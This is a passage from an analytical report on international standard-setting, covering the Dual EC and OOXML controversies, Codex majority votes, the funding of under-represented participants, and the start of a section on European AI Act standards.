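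During the session, the chair sums up the discussion and decides whether the committee agrees. Because Codex prefers consensus to voting, this summary often determines the outcome. Delegates have a check on the chair because they adopt the session's report, normally on the last day, and can ask for corrections.

The front-of-pack label guidelines show that leading the drafting does not guarantee control of the result. Costa Rica, with its all-industry delegation, co-led the group that wrote the drafts, yet the committee rejected or diluted the food companies' main requests. The drafters decided what the committee would argue about, but not the outcome on these points. This was probably partly because health groups and several governments were watching the subject closely, which is not true of most food standards.

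### A random-number generator with a hidden weakness

The best-known case of what control over a text can do is ISO/IEC 18031, a joint ISO and IEC cryptography standard on generating random numbers. Encryption depends on random numbers that nobody else can guess. Computers usually produce them with a generator, which stretches a short secret number into a long stream of digits. The standard appeared in 2005 and included a generator called Dual EC, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included Dual EC in an American standard in 2006.

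Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a set of points with its own rules of addition. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out which number somebody used is practically impossible. The generator starts with a secret number, s. In each round it calculates s × Q and outputs all but 16 bits of the result's first coordinate. It then calculates s × P, and the first coordinate of that point becomes the next s.

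Suppose somebody knows a number d for which P = d × Q. She takes one block of output and tries all 65,536 possible values of the missing 16 bits, which takes a computer very little time. One of them gives her the point s × Q. Multiplying it by d gives d × s × Q, which is the same as s × P and contains the generator's next secret. She checks her guesses against the following output to find the right one, and from then on she can predict everything the generator produces.

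Anyone who chose the points could have picked such a d first and calculated P from Q. The American standard printed the two points with no explanation of where they came from. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the weakness at a cryptography conference. They did not accuse anyone of putting it there, and could not have known whether anyone had d.

In September 2013, The New York Times reported on classified documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. According to the newspaper, NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness and pushed the standard on the international group. According to one memo, the NSA eventually became "the sole editor". Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC, and it later removed the generator from its standard.

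The record supports the conclusion that an agency with an interest in weak encryption helped to write the text, and that other countries' experts let the two unexplained points through. Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA kept d or used it. The newspaper quoted only a few words from the memos, and they don't make clear how the editing worked in the ISO and IEC committee, as opposed to the American one.

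Voting and the comment procedure did not protect the standard, because the problem lay in two constants that looked as random as any others. Opponents of the Codex labels, by contrast, could see what was at stake by reading the text. A mirror committee can guard against a similar problem by asking how the drafters arrived at each constant, threshold or reference dataset, and by having someone repeat the calculation. If the drafters can't explain a number, the committee has a sound technical reason to vote no.

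### Small countries and failed drafts

Small countries can lead drafting. In 2023, Sweden ran 26 ISO secretariats and Switzerland 19, compared with 18 for Canada and 11 for India. The Netherlands supplied 63 convenors, more than Australia or Italy. Jamaica, Kenya, Senegal and Uganda each ran one secretariat. Most of the small countries with many posts are rich, however, which is consistent with the cost of the work. For a country that can pay for only a few people, a convenorship in a field it knows well is a more realistic aim than a secretariat, and a few well-prepared experts may achieve more than a large, uncoordinated delegation.

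Officers also can't advance a bad draft very far on their own. If too few countries keep experts in the working group and a new call doesn't find more, the project needs the technical management board's permission to continue. China, now the third-largest holder of ISO posts, failed in the 2000s to get WAPI, its security standard for wireless networks, adopted internationally. According to Asia Business Daily, China began investing heavily in international standards after that defeat.

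Formal rejection is rare, as ISO's 2001 ballots showed. If many weak drafts are stopped, most are stopped before the vote, when they are rewritten, delayed or cancelled.

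## Casting the vote

Under ISO/IEC rules, an enquiry draft or final draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast, whether by P-members or other countries, are against. Abstentions do not count.

The first test gives extra weight to countries that have committed to the work, and the second lets every other member help block a text that its firms or regulators may have to use.

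A mirror committee with serious doubts about a draft helps it by abstaining instead of voting against it. If 18 P-members vote for a draft and 12 against, it gets 60% of the votes and fails. If four of the opponents abstain instead, it gets 18 of 26 votes, or 69%, and passes the first test.

### What a "no" is worth

A no vote without technical reasons is treated as an abstention. If it is unclear whether the comments are technical, the committee manager has two weeks after the ballot to contact the country, and if the two can't agree, the technical management board decides. The rule makes it harder for a country to block a text just because it would help a foreign competitor, although a country with that motive can often find a technical reason. The working group also learns from the reasons what it would have to change.

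Because a yes vote can't be conditional, a country that wants changes votes no, lists them, and says it will vote yes if they are made. The committee must make "every attempt" to resolve negative votes, and if the draft has failed, it needs some countries to switch to yes. A few countries can ask for a lot when the ballot is close, but one objector can't stop a draft that nobody else opposes. Many drafts face no opposition, as ISO's 2001 ballots showed.

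### How OOXML failed and then passed

Office Open XML, or OOXML, is the set of file formats in which Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint store documents. Microsoft gave the specification to Ecma International, an industry association, which published it as an Ecma standard and submitted it to ISO/IEC JTC 1 in December 2006. ISO had already published a rival standard, the OpenDocument Format, and many governments wanted to buy software that used standard formats.

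Ecma used a "fast track" that skipped the working group and committee drafts. National bodies had a month to point out conflicts with existing standards and then five months to vote on a text of about 6,000 pages.

The ballot closed on 2 September 2007. Cover Pages' *Ballot Close on ISO/IEC DIS 29500* (2007) reproduces the official announcement that 53% of the P-members' votes were in favour and 26% of all votes were against, so the draft failed both tests. After a meeting to revise the text, countries could change their votes, and ISO (2008) announced new figures of 75% and 14%. Effi (2008), a Finnish digital rights group that opposed the format, published the vote counts, which give the same percentages.

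| | P-members: yes–no–abstain | In favour (at least 66.7%) | All members: yes–no–abstain | Against (at most 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 17–15–9 | 17 of 32 = 53.1% | 51–18–18 | 18 of 69 = 26.1% |
| March 2008 | 24–8–9 | 24 of 32 = 75.0% | 61–10–16 | 10 of 71 = 14.1% |

In 2007 the draft came within one vote of passing the second test. If one opponent had abstained, 17 of 68 votes would have been against, exactly the quarter allowed. The draft was further from passing the first test, which required 22 of the 32 votes, so five P-members had to switch from no to yes. By March 2008 seven had done so, and three that had abstained also voted yes. Of the countries that had voted yes, one switched to no and two abstained. The standard would have failed if three of the final yes votes had been no votes.

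Microsoft's press release on the first ballot reported support from 51 members, or 74% of the qualified votes. The figure is correct, but the draft needed 75% on that test, and the release omitted the 53% support among P-members.

National bodies had attached 3,500 comments to their votes. Removing duplicates left just over a thousand issues, which delegates met to resolve in Geneva over five days in February 2008. They discussed the issues that countries had marked as priorities, such as accessibility and date formats, and settled the rest by voting on Ecma's proposed answers. Five eight-hour days would have allowed a little over two minutes for each of the 1,027 answers. According to South Africa's standards body, the meeting discussed 67 of them.

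Countries then had 30 days to reconsider their votes, with a list of agreed changes but no finished text. A country that had voted no in order to get changes had to judge from these editing instructions whether it had got them. Linux Magazine's *Microsoft's OOXML is an ISO Standard* lists Britain, Denmark, Ireland, South Korea and the Czech Republic among the new supporters.

Eleven countries upgraded to P-member before the first ballot, according to *Microsoft Fails to Gain Approval for OOXML*, a blog post by a supporter of the rival format. Nine of them voted yes, one voted no and one abstained. Without them, the draft would have had 8 of 22 votes, or 36%, instead of 53%. The blogger suspected that Microsoft had urged them to upgrade, but admitted that he could only infer this from how they voted.

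Assuming all eleven newcomers voted in 2008 as they had in 2007, the draft would have got 15 of 22 votes (68%) without them, just enough to pass. This check is rough, because some of the eleven may have changed their votes, but it suggests that switches by older members mattered more to the final result than the newcomers did. Effi also tested whether perceived corruption was linked to yes votes. Countries with more perceived corruption were more likely to vote yes in 2007, but Effi found no significant correlation in 2008, when the standard passed.

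### The late joiners in Sweden

The Swedish Standards Institute (SIS) had spent six months discussing OOXML in a working group, and most people expected the group to reject it. The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007) reports that more than 20 companies, many with strong links to Microsoft, joined in the days before the decisive meeting, some of them at the door. The vote was 25 in favour, 6 against and 3 abstaining, according to The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007). IDM's *Controversy Mars Swedish OOXML Vote* counts 23 new companies, all of which were certified Microsoft partners and voted yes. If that is right, only two of the yes votes came from existing members.

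An SIS spokeswoman told The Local that the rules allowed companies to sign up at the last minute and that "both sides joined very late". A small company paid 2,000 kronor to join SIS and 15,000 to join the working group, so 23 small companies would have paid about 391,000 kronor, or roughly $52,000 at the time.

A Microsoft employee had also emailed partners, offering marketing help and extra support if they joined and voted yes. In *Open XML*, a blog post about the Swedish vote, Microsoft replied that the email went to two partners and broke company policy, and that the employee withdrew it within hours. The company said that its managers had reported the email to SIS and that the email had not affected the vote. It also said that IBM, which opposed the format, had called many of the same partners to ask them to vote no, and that Google, too, had joined SIS late. BetaNews' *Swedish Standards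 Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007) reported that a second Microsoft manager gave a somewhat different account, in which the offer included money, though he implied that none was paid.

SIS annulled the vote a few days later because it had evidence that one participant had voted more than once, not because of the new members or the email (The Register, *SIS nixes OOXML approval*, 2007). There was no time for another meeting before the international deadline, so Sweden abstained. If nobody had voted twice, SIS would apparently have submitted a yes vote decided by companies that had taken no part in six months of discussion.

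The draft would still have failed in 2007 if Sweden had voted yes. Votes against it would have been 18 of 70, or 25.7%, and support among the P-members would still have been far short of two-thirds.

### The overruled majority in Norway

In 2007 Norway voted no and sent twelve comments. Linux Today's *Norway Decides* describes this as a "conditional yes", because Norway would vote for the format if the problems were fixed. After the Geneva meeting, the mirror committee had to decide whether the problems had been fixed.

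Norway's mirror committee on the Office Open XML (OOXML) document format met on 28 March 2008, the day before the voting deadline. According to a member whose account appears in *OOXML Woes Continue as Norway Files Protest with ISO*, 19 members were against approval and 5 in favour. The staff of the national body, Standard Norway, voted yes, saying that the format would improve once it was an international standard.

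The committee's chairman, Steve Pepper, protested to ISO and asked it to suspend the Norwegian vote. Venn, Aas and colleagues (2008), 19 members of the committee, confirmed his account in a letter to ISO. According to a list in digi.no, a Norwegian technology news site, the critics judged that the Geneva meeting had ignored nine of Norway's comments, partly accepted two and fully accepted one. In September, 13 of the committee's 23 members resigned. In a letter reprinted in iTnews' *Norway ISO members walk out over OOXML* (2008), they complained that Standard Norway had trusted 37 identical letters from Microsoft partners more than its own committee. iTnews reports the committee's split as 21 to 2, rather than 19 to 5, but every account has a large majority against.

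Standard Norway also defended itself in a press release, arguing, in one critic's summary, that the March meeting could not decide the matter alone because more replies to a public consultation in August 2007 had been in favour than against. This argument has some merit, because a mirror committee filled with campaigners may be less representative than a consultation. But most respondents could not have known what the Geneva meeting would change, which was the question in March. If the staff thought there was no consensus either way, ISO's advice is to abstain.

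Norway's vote did not decide the outcome either. With Norway against, the draft would have had 23 of 32 votes, or 72%.

In the United States, the national body's vote followed its committee's. NIST (2008), the federal standards agency and a committee member, reports that 11 members voted yes, 4 voted no, one abstained and one did not vote. Microsoft complained that Red Hat, a software company, had joined a lower-level American committee late just to vote no.

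### The appeals and the rules since

The national bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. South Africa objected to how the comments were handled in Geneva, and warned that large multinational companies could influence many national bodies at once and so outvote legitimate concerns. Venezuela argued that countries had been given far too much to analyse in the time allowed.

The heads of ISO and the IEC answered each point in a memo to their management boards, which Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008) transcribes. They said that the delegates themselves had agreed, by 29 votes to none with two abstentions, to settle the undiscussed comments by voting, and that the rules did not require a final text before countries reconsidered their votes. They also said that it was for national bodies to judge whether countries had had enough time and whether the draft was good enough for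 the fast track, and that they had done so when they voted. They recommended that the boards take the appeals no further.

That answer seems to interpret the rules correctly, but it assumes that each national vote reflects the country's considered judgement, and the votes in Sweden and Norway had given reasons to doubt that. ISO had no procedure for examining how a country had reached its vote, and the losing minority within a country had nowhere else to take its complaint.

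In August 2008 ISO and the IEC announced that no appeal against OOXML had won the two-thirds support from board members needed to proceed. In their statement, reproduced in *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals*, they promised to use the experience to improve the procedures. Six national bodies, including South Africa's, responded by questioning ISO's relevance, according to Mail & Guardian's *SA joins ISO dissent over Microsoft decision* (2008). The approved text differed substantially from the format used by Microsoft's Office 2007, so the standard did not at first describe the product it was meant to open up.

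Today's rules would have ended OOXML's fast-track process in 2007, though ISO/IEC do not name OOXML as the reason for them. When an outside organisation submits a finished document, the P-members first vote for four weeks on whether to consider it, and two-thirds of those voting must agree. The fast-track process ends if the document then fails the enquiry ballot, or if it passes but needs immediate technical changes. The text can then continue only through the normal stages, with working groups and committee drafts, and only if the submitter chose that option at the start.

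A country may still change its membership status at any time, and the international rules let each national body decide who can join a mirror committee, when a new member can vote, and whether staff can overrule the result.

### Two ciphers that the experts kept out

An objection can also succeed well before the enquiry ballot. In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small devices with little computing power. Two years later, it proposed adding them to ISO/IEC 29192-2, the standard for lightweight block ciphers, which another subcommittee of JTC 1 maintains.

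Reuters reported in 2017 that academic and industry experts from Germany, Japan, Israel and other countries opposed the Simon and Speck ciphers because they feared the NSA was promoting ciphers it could break. Some cited Dual EC, a weakened random number generator that had passed through the same standards system. They also objected that the designers had published little of their own analysis and that the smallest versions used short keys and blocks.

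The NSA replied that many outside researchers had studied the ciphers without breaking them. In 2017 it offered to withdraw all but the strongest versions, much as a submitter might change a text to turn a conditional no into a yes. The subcommittee still dropped the project in April 2018.

The committee stage runs on consensus, so the opponents did not need a quarter of the world's votes. They had also spent about three years in the meetings as named experts and could ask for the reasoning behind particular parameters. Few of the countries that voted on OOXML's 6,000 pages could have done the same.

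It is unclear whether the outcome improved security. Nobody has publicly broken the full versions of Simon or Speck, and the experts may have excluded two sound ciphers because of who designed them. But people are supposed to have reason to trust a cipher before they use it, and the standard already contained alternatives. The exclusion was also incomplete, because in October 2018 another JTC 1 subcommittee, which deals with radio tags like those used to track goods, published both ciphers in its own series, ISO/IEC 29167. A national body that opposes something in one mirror committee should therefore check whether another is considering the same proposal.

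### Two narrow votes in Codex

If governments can't reach consensus, Codex can adopt a standard by a simple majority of the votes cast. In two such votes, standards passed although nearly half the voters opposed them.

In July 1995 the Codex Commission approved standards for five growth hormones given to cattle by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. It had rejected them four years earlier. The United States wanted the standards because the European Community banned meat from treated cattle. In July 2012 the Commission approved residue limits for ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, by 69 votes to 67, again with 7 abstentions. If one country had changed sides, the vote would have been tied and the limits would not have passed.

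Neither the hormone standards nor the ractopamine limits would have come close to approval under ISO's rule. The vote was 53% to 47% in favour of the hormone standards and 51% to 49% in favour of the ractopamine limits.

The narrow majority did not affect the hormone standards' legal force. The United States and Canada challenged the European ban at the WTO, and in 1997 the panel declined to consider whether Codex had adopted the standards by consensus or by a wide or narrow majority. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body required countries to follow Codex less closely than the panel had, but it still found against the ban because the Europeans had not based it on a proper risk assessment.

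The countries that lost the votes did not give way. The European Union kept its ban on hormone-treated beef and from 1999 accepted American retaliatory tariffs on up to $116.8 million of trade a year. The EU and China also kept their bans on ractopamine, and Russia tightened its import controls within months of the vote on the drug. The EU's food safety agency had objected that the main human study had only six volunteers, and the vote, won by a majority of two, did not resolve that objection. In 2019 the meat companies Tyson Foods and JBS announced that they would stop buying pigs raised on ractopamine, largely so that they could sell pork to China.

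Supporters of the votes fairly argue that Codex's own scientific advisers had judged the residues safe at the proposed limits, and that science would count for little if governments could block a limit indefinitely for other reasons. Consensus gives a determined minority a veto, and the ractopamine limits had already been delayed for four years. Codex still votes occasionally, as it did in 2023 on zilpaterol, a related drug. But a standard works mainly because people use it, and a two-vote majority can't make the 67 countries that voted against the limits use them.

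### Signs of a packed committee before the ballot

The irregularities in the OOXML vote became news only after the national decisions, but members could have seen many of the signs earlier.

Joining dates are the easiest evidence to check, since a national body can compare them with the ballot's opening and closing dates. Committees normally gain members when a subject becomes controversial, and in Sweden the new members came from both sides. It is more suspicious if most of them join in the last week, depend on the same company for business, and have sent no comments on the draft. A company that joins because the standard affects it will usually have comments on at least one clause.

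Identical letters are another sign of coordination. When 37 organisations send the same letter, they are making only one argument. Staff can count the arguments separately from the signatures and show the committee both numbers.

The international equivalent is a group of countries that upgrade to P-member shortly before a ballot. A mirror committee can look for this by comparing ISO's public list of members when a ballot opens with the list from a few months earlier. It can also check the new P-members' comments, since a yes without comments on a long and disputed text may mean that nobody read it.

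Members should know from the committee's rules, before a ballot opens, how soon a new member may vote, whether one organisation can cast several votes, and who decides if the committee is divided. If staff answer these questions only after members have shown their preferences, staff can choose the answers that produce the result they want.

A simple precaution is to let newcomers speak and submit comments immediately but vote only on drafts circulated after they join. The drawback is that a patients' group that has just heard about a standard can't vote on the current draft either. A national body that doesn't want such a rule can still count each vote twice, with and without the recent members. In Sweden, on IDM's figures, excluding recent members would have changed the result from 25–6 in favour to 2–6 against. A chair who sees a reversal like that before the deadline has time to ask the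 newcomers for their technical reasons.

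## Paying for those who are absent

A rush of new members, as in Sweden, is unusual. More often, people whom a standard will affect never join the committee. A participation gap is a lasting difference between those affected by a standard and those able to take part in writing it. Governments and standards bodies have tried for decades to close this gap with funding.

Funding may bring more people to meetings, lead to more comments, and change the text of the standard. These effects are easy to confuse. Most of the published evidence is about attendance, which is the easiest to count but matters least to the people the standard affects.

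### Who is missing

About 600 delegates from 119 countries attended the annual session of the Codex Commission in July 2026, according to Keller and Heckman's *Main Outcome of the 49th meeting of the Codex Alimentarius Commission*. Codex has 188 member countries, so 69 sent nobody, although delegates could join by Zoom. The specialist committees draw fewer countries. Between 2015 and 2019 the nutrition committee averaged 68 delegations per meeting, about 30 from high-income countries and fewer than five from low-income ones.

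Codex's surveys of how members use its texts give a rough idea of who responds to written requests. In 2022, 98 of the 189 members answered, including 18 of the 49 in Africa (Food Safety News, *Mainly positive findings from the first Codex survey*). In 2024 the number rose to 134, or 71% (Food Safety News, *Codex survey shows overall support but areas to improve*, 2025). But answering a questionnaire is much easier than commenting on a draft standard, so fewer members probably comment on drafts regularly.

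Most ISO members, as the count of secretariats showed, run no committee at all.

Rich countries have gaps of their own. Consumer interests make up less than 1% of the participants recorded in ISO's technical bodies, according to *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025). The Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) led this report for an EU forum, together with consumer, union and small-business groups that want better access for themselves. CEN and CENELEC also took part, so it is more than a lobbying document. Among European national standards bodies, 57% permanently include small firms and groups such as consumers and unions in their governing or advisory bodies, and 27% do not include them at all.

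Consumer groups, unions and small firms are absent mostly for economic reasons. A company can treat an expert's time on a committee as an investment, because the standard will affect the market for its products. A consumer group or a union sells nothing that would repay the cost, so it can take part only if somebody else pays. A small firm has something to sell, but it must spread the cost of an expert over far fewer sales than a large firm.

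### The Codex Trust Fund

FAO and WHO set up the donor-funded Codex Trust Fund to help poorer countries take part in setting food standards. The group that planned it had to revise the eligibility rules to balance the wishes of likely donors and likely recipients, according to Codex Alimentarius' *FAO/WHO Trust Fund for Participation of Developing Countries in Codex Standard-Setting Procedures*.

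Between 2004 and 2015 the Fund supported more than 2,300 participants and trained more than 1,200 people (Codex Alimentarius' *FAO/WHO Codex Trust Fund*). At the $3,000 per trip assumed earlier for a standards expert, 2,300 trips would have cost about $7 million. Evaluators reviewed the Fund ten and a half years into its twelve-year term to help FAO, WHO and member governments decide what should follow it (WHO (2025)).

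The second phase began in January 2016 and concentrated on national institutions, which suggests that FAO and WHO no longer thought attendance was enough. The phase started 43 projects involving 62 countries, according to Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund*. In 2025, Zambia trained people to use Codex's electronic working tools, East African countries held a course on producing and submitting data, and South Sudan ran workshops on its national Codex structures.

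Codex Alimentarius credits these projects with more proposals for new work, more national positions and more data from poorer countries. That would be an example of the second result, more comments. But the claim comes from the organisations that ran the Fund, and they don't report how many comments were submitted before and after.

At least one project led to a standard. Bhutan, with Nepal and India, led the drafting of a standard for large cardamom, a spice grown mainly in the eastern Himalayas. Codex Alimentarius' *CTF / Strengthening food safety through global collaboration* (2025) presents this work as a success for the Fund, and the Commission adopted the standard in July 2026. This is an achievement for a country of Bhutan's size, but the main growers wanted the standard, India hosts the spice committee, and few other countries had a reason to object. Like Peru's asparagus, it shows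 that a small exporter can get its own product onto the agenda, which is easier than changing a text that large exporters care about.

The Fund has since run out of money. In September 2025, Food Safety News' *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice* (2025) reported that new projects could not start and several active ones had stopped. Two months later, Codex's executive committee noted that the Fund was closing and recommended that members consider other ways to support the countries it had served (Codex Alimentarius' *CCEXEC89 / The Executive Committee sets the stage for the Commission*). FAO told the working group of the Standards and Trade Development Facility, which helps developing countries meet food safety rules for trade, that the Facility could not replace the Fund. It explained that the Fund had been designed specifically to strengthen national Codex institutions (STDF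 (2026)).

### What the attendance records can show

*The Nexus between the World Trade Organization and Codex Alimentarius* (Klotz, 2018) presents the longest record of who takes part in Codex meetings, based on the participant lists in 871 meeting reports from 43 committees between 1963 and 2015. Klotz copied the number of delegates from each list by hand because the reports' formats varied too much for a program to read.

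Klotz treats Codex as a network in which each country or organisation is linked to every committee it attends, with a stronger link the more delegates it sends. A country's position can then be measured by how many committees it attends and how many delegates it sends in total. The delegate count matters because almost every country attends the Commission at some point, so attendance alone is weak evidence of influence.

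| Yearly average | Before 1995 | After 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries at any Codex meeting | 74 | 144 |
| Countries at the Commission | 56 | 121 |
| Delegates from countries | 974 | 2,449 |
| Delegates from non-governmental organisations | 103 | 366 |

Attendance roughly doubled, but the gap between large and small delegations widened. The ten best-connected countries over the whole period were all rich, with the United States first. The number of delegates from non-governmental organisations, most of which are industry associations, grew faster than the number from countries.

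Klotz asked whether the WTO agreements of 1995 made Codex more political, but offers only a preliminary description of the data. The paper does not test the Trust Fund's effect, though it helps show the Fund's relative scale. In its first phase, the Fund supported about 190 participants a year. If each attended one meeting a year, they made up roughly one in thirteen of the delegates that countries sent. Attendance had begun to rise during the trade negotiations of the late 1980s, long before the Fund existed.

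In 2026, 119 countries attended the Commission, slightly fewer than the 1995 to 2015 average of 121. The comparison is crude, because a few years in that period may have been unusually high, but it gives no sign that the Fund permanently raised the number of countries attending.

A better test could compare each country's attendance and written comments before, during and after its support with those of similar countries that received none. The Fund's records should show which countries received support and when it ended. This test would measure attendance and comments, but not changes to the text.

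### ISO's pairings and the IPCC's travel money

ISO created its Committee on Developing Country Matters in 1961, when newly independent countries were joining. Delimatsis and colleagues recount that these countries had little interest in standards for nuts and bolts and wanted ISO to work on their own problems. ISO added two cheaper kinds of membership, in 1964 and 1992, which let a country follow the work but not vote on it.

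In 1985 ISO added a programme that offered training, manuals and sponsored travel to technical meetings. In 2003 it introduced "twinning", in which a developed and a developing country cooperate, for example by leading a working group together, and in 2007 it expanded the idea into "partnering". Since then it has used five-year action plans.

The share of ISO committee leadership posts held outside the OECD and China has barely changed, although twinning should have raised it. The counts may leave out the junior partner in a pair, and the share might have fallen without the programme. Twinning also has a built-in weakness, because the junior partner learns the job from a country with its own interests in the text.

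The IPCC pays travel costs for authors and government delegates from developing countries and economies in transition, using a trust fund to which governments contribute voluntarily. The bureau selects authors before they receive this money, so it is hard to separate the fund's effect on authorship from that of the bureau's rules on balance. Travel money does not help reviewers, who work from home, and developing countries supplied a much smaller share of reviewers than of authors. Tickets cover only the planned dates, which hurts small delegations when a session overruns, as in Hangzhou.

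### The EU's grants

The EU pays four European groups every year to represent people who would otherwise be missing from standards committees. The European Commission gave the average yearly amounts in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who was investigating how the EU adopts AI standards. These amounts cover all of the groups' standards work, including AI. The liaison figures in the table are from January 2025 and count the ISO and IEC committees and working groups in which each group has its own seat.

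| Group | Represents | Yearly EU grant | ISO liaisons | IEC liaisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | 25 | 7 |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | 38 | 13 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | 14 | 0 |
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | 38 | 1 |

Together the grants total about €4.2 million a year and pay for technical work, policy work and publicity. By the earlier estimate of what an active expert costs, ETUC's grant would support about 15 experts if it paid for nothing else.

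The grants have increased attendance. According to the Commission, the groups' participation in technical committees and working groups grew as their funding rose. On JTC 21, the European AI committee, ANEC has experts in every working group and SBS provides the convenor of one. ECOS gets more than twice as much money as ETUC but mostly monitors the AI work.

The groups have also gained a formal way to comment. They have the right to join any CEN or CENELEC committee and can submit an official opinion on a draft during the enquiry or the final vote, though the opinion does not count as a vote.

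The Commission offers no evidence that the texts changed, and as the funder it has a reason to believe the money was well spent. SBS's convenor must be neutral, so her position doesn't prove influence either.

The EU's grants are more secure than the Codex Trust Fund was, because they have a legal basis in the EU's regulation on standards. But the groups that receive them depend on the Commission for funding, and the Commission also requests many of the standards. This gives the groups some reason to be less critical of a text that the Commission wants quickly.

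### Why extra delegates have so little effect

One explanation is that a delegate whose travel is funded may reach a Codex session after an electronic working group has settled most of the text. Joining such a group requires no travel, so a country that doesn't join either hasn't heard of it or has nobody to do the work.

This points to a lack of organisation at home. Without a national committee, a delegate has no agreed position to defend and nobody to ask which compromises would be acceptable. Members who answered the 2022 Codex survey named low awareness of Codex in their own countries as a main barrier, along with language, money and the time texts take. Travel costs also seem to be only part of the problem, since 69 countries missed a meeting they could have joined by Zoom. However, a poor internet connection or an unsuitable time zone can also keep people away.

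A country may also have no data of its own. Codex relies on measurements from its members when it sets a limit on a contaminant. Suppose a committee has 900 samples of a spice and wants a lead limit that 95% of them would meet. A country with lead-rich soil sent no samples, and all of its spice contains more lead than any of the 900, so its whole harvest would fail. If it had sent 100 samples, the committee would have needed a limit that 950 of the 1,000 could meet, and half of the country's samples would have passed. Without those samples, its delegate can say that the limit is unfair but has no data to support the objection.

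Countries without data depend more on scientific advice from FAO and WHO, and that advice is also under pressure. According to Food Safety News, WHO said in 2025 that it might assess fewer food additives and hold fewer or shorter meetings of the joint expert committee that assesses them.

Staff turnover is harder to document. The first phase of the Trust Fund trained about 100 people a year for well over 100 developing and transition countries, or less than one person per country each year. If that person changed jobs, the country lost the benefit of the training. Researchers could check the participant lists to see how many trained officials were still attending five years later.

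For poorer countries, the lack of a national committee is probably the biggest problem, because it makes the others worse. A standing committee hears about new work earlier, knows which laboratory has measurements, and continues when one official leaves. It cannot pay for a laboratory, though, so it would only partly solve the lack of data. The second phase of the Trust Fund was a reasonable attempt to address the missing committees, but it ended too early to show whether it worked. South Sudan's workshops on national structures took place only weeks before the executive committee noted the closure.

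### Seats outside the national delegation

The four European groups have paid staff and hear about projects early, so these explanations fit them less well. Their difficulty is getting into ISO and IEC committees. They can work through the national mirror committees, but a view held by a minority in every country can disappear there. Liaison status lets an international or regional organisation bypass these committees by sending its own experts to working groups and commenting on drafts. An organisation with a few supporters in each of twenty countries can then present their shared view directly.

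This matters even to a group that cares only about European law. By June 2023, about 34% of CEN's standards came from ISO and 74% of CENELEC's from the IEC. About 40% of the standards cited in support of EU legislation were identical, or nearly so, to ISO or IEC texts. When ISO or the IEC leads the drafting, the four groups lose the right to a seat that they have in European drafting. They can still comment during the European enquiry, but without a liaison they cannot attend the ISO or IEC meeting where delegates decide what to do with the comments.

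The first of the two main limits of liaison status is that a liaison organisation has no vote. This matters little in a working group, where experts seek agreement and a good argument can succeed whoever makes it. It matters much more at the enquiry, when a committee has to try to resolve every negative vote. The committee has to do this for a union's objection only if a national body adopts the objection and votes no.

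The second limit is that national bodies decide who gets in. An organisation has to apply separately to each committee, whose national members vote on the application. According to ECOS, some committees have rejected ECOS, ETUC and SBS. The rules set no deadline for the vote, so an applicant can miss the stage it wanted to comment on. Consumers have a standing forum in ISO, the Committee on Consumer Policy, but it writes no standards and its members are national standards bodies.

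There is a good argument for keeping some control over admission, because industry associations can apply too. In Codex, where observers have direct seats, industry associations greatly outnumber consumer and health groups. Klotz found that one association of pesticide makers sent an average of ten delegates to the committee on pesticide residues, more than any country did. Making direct seats easier to get without paying for public-interest groups to fill them could therefore widen the gap in representation between industry and those groups.

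The EU sets criteria in law for the groups it funds and gives those groups a right to take part. ISO and the IEC could automatically admit organisations that meet published criteria on membership and funding, but national bodies would have to give up some control. More modestly, ECOS and its partners ask European national bodies to vote yes on the four groups' applications instead of abstaining. Any mirror committee can do this for an applicant it considers useful, once it has checked who the applicant's members are and who pays for the applicant's work.

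## European AI standards as a test case

JTC 21 is the European committee for AI standards. Its standards will help determine whether a company has complied with the EU's AI Act. The committee includes publicly funded consumer, union and small-business members. Its membership list is confidential, and multinational companies have offices in many of the countries that vote on its drafts.

### What the Act leaves open

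The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people for credit. Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and make their systems accurate and secure. The Act states these duties in general terms. For example, it requires the risk that remains after safeguards to be acceptable, but doesn't define an acceptable level.

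The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in 2023 to supply the detail missing from the AI Act, and revised its request in 2025, after the Act had become law. Nationally appointed experts in their joint committee, JTC 21, write the drafts, the national standards bodies vote on them, and the Commission checks each standard against the Act before citing it. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance. A vague standard would therefore leave the provider to decide what it means.

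Earlier harmonised standards mostly dealt with the safety of products such as toys and medical devices. Those for the AI Act also have to protect fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination. A laboratory can test whether a toy burns too easily, but no test can determine how large a gap between men's and women's rejection rates is fair in a recruitment system. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who has worked on the standards, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company's system could still do harm even if the company completed every prescribed step against bias.

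Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), based partly on interviews with JTC 21 experts, finds that standards bodies avoid hard choices by keeping their texts general. As a result, the standards largely repeat the ethical principles they were meant to turn into practical measures. Gornet would prefer standards for particular uses, where experts can set specific requirements.

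The Commission's request covers high-risk systems but not the general-purpose models behind chatbots, for which the Act relies on a code of practice written outside JTC 21.

### Who runs the committee and who votes

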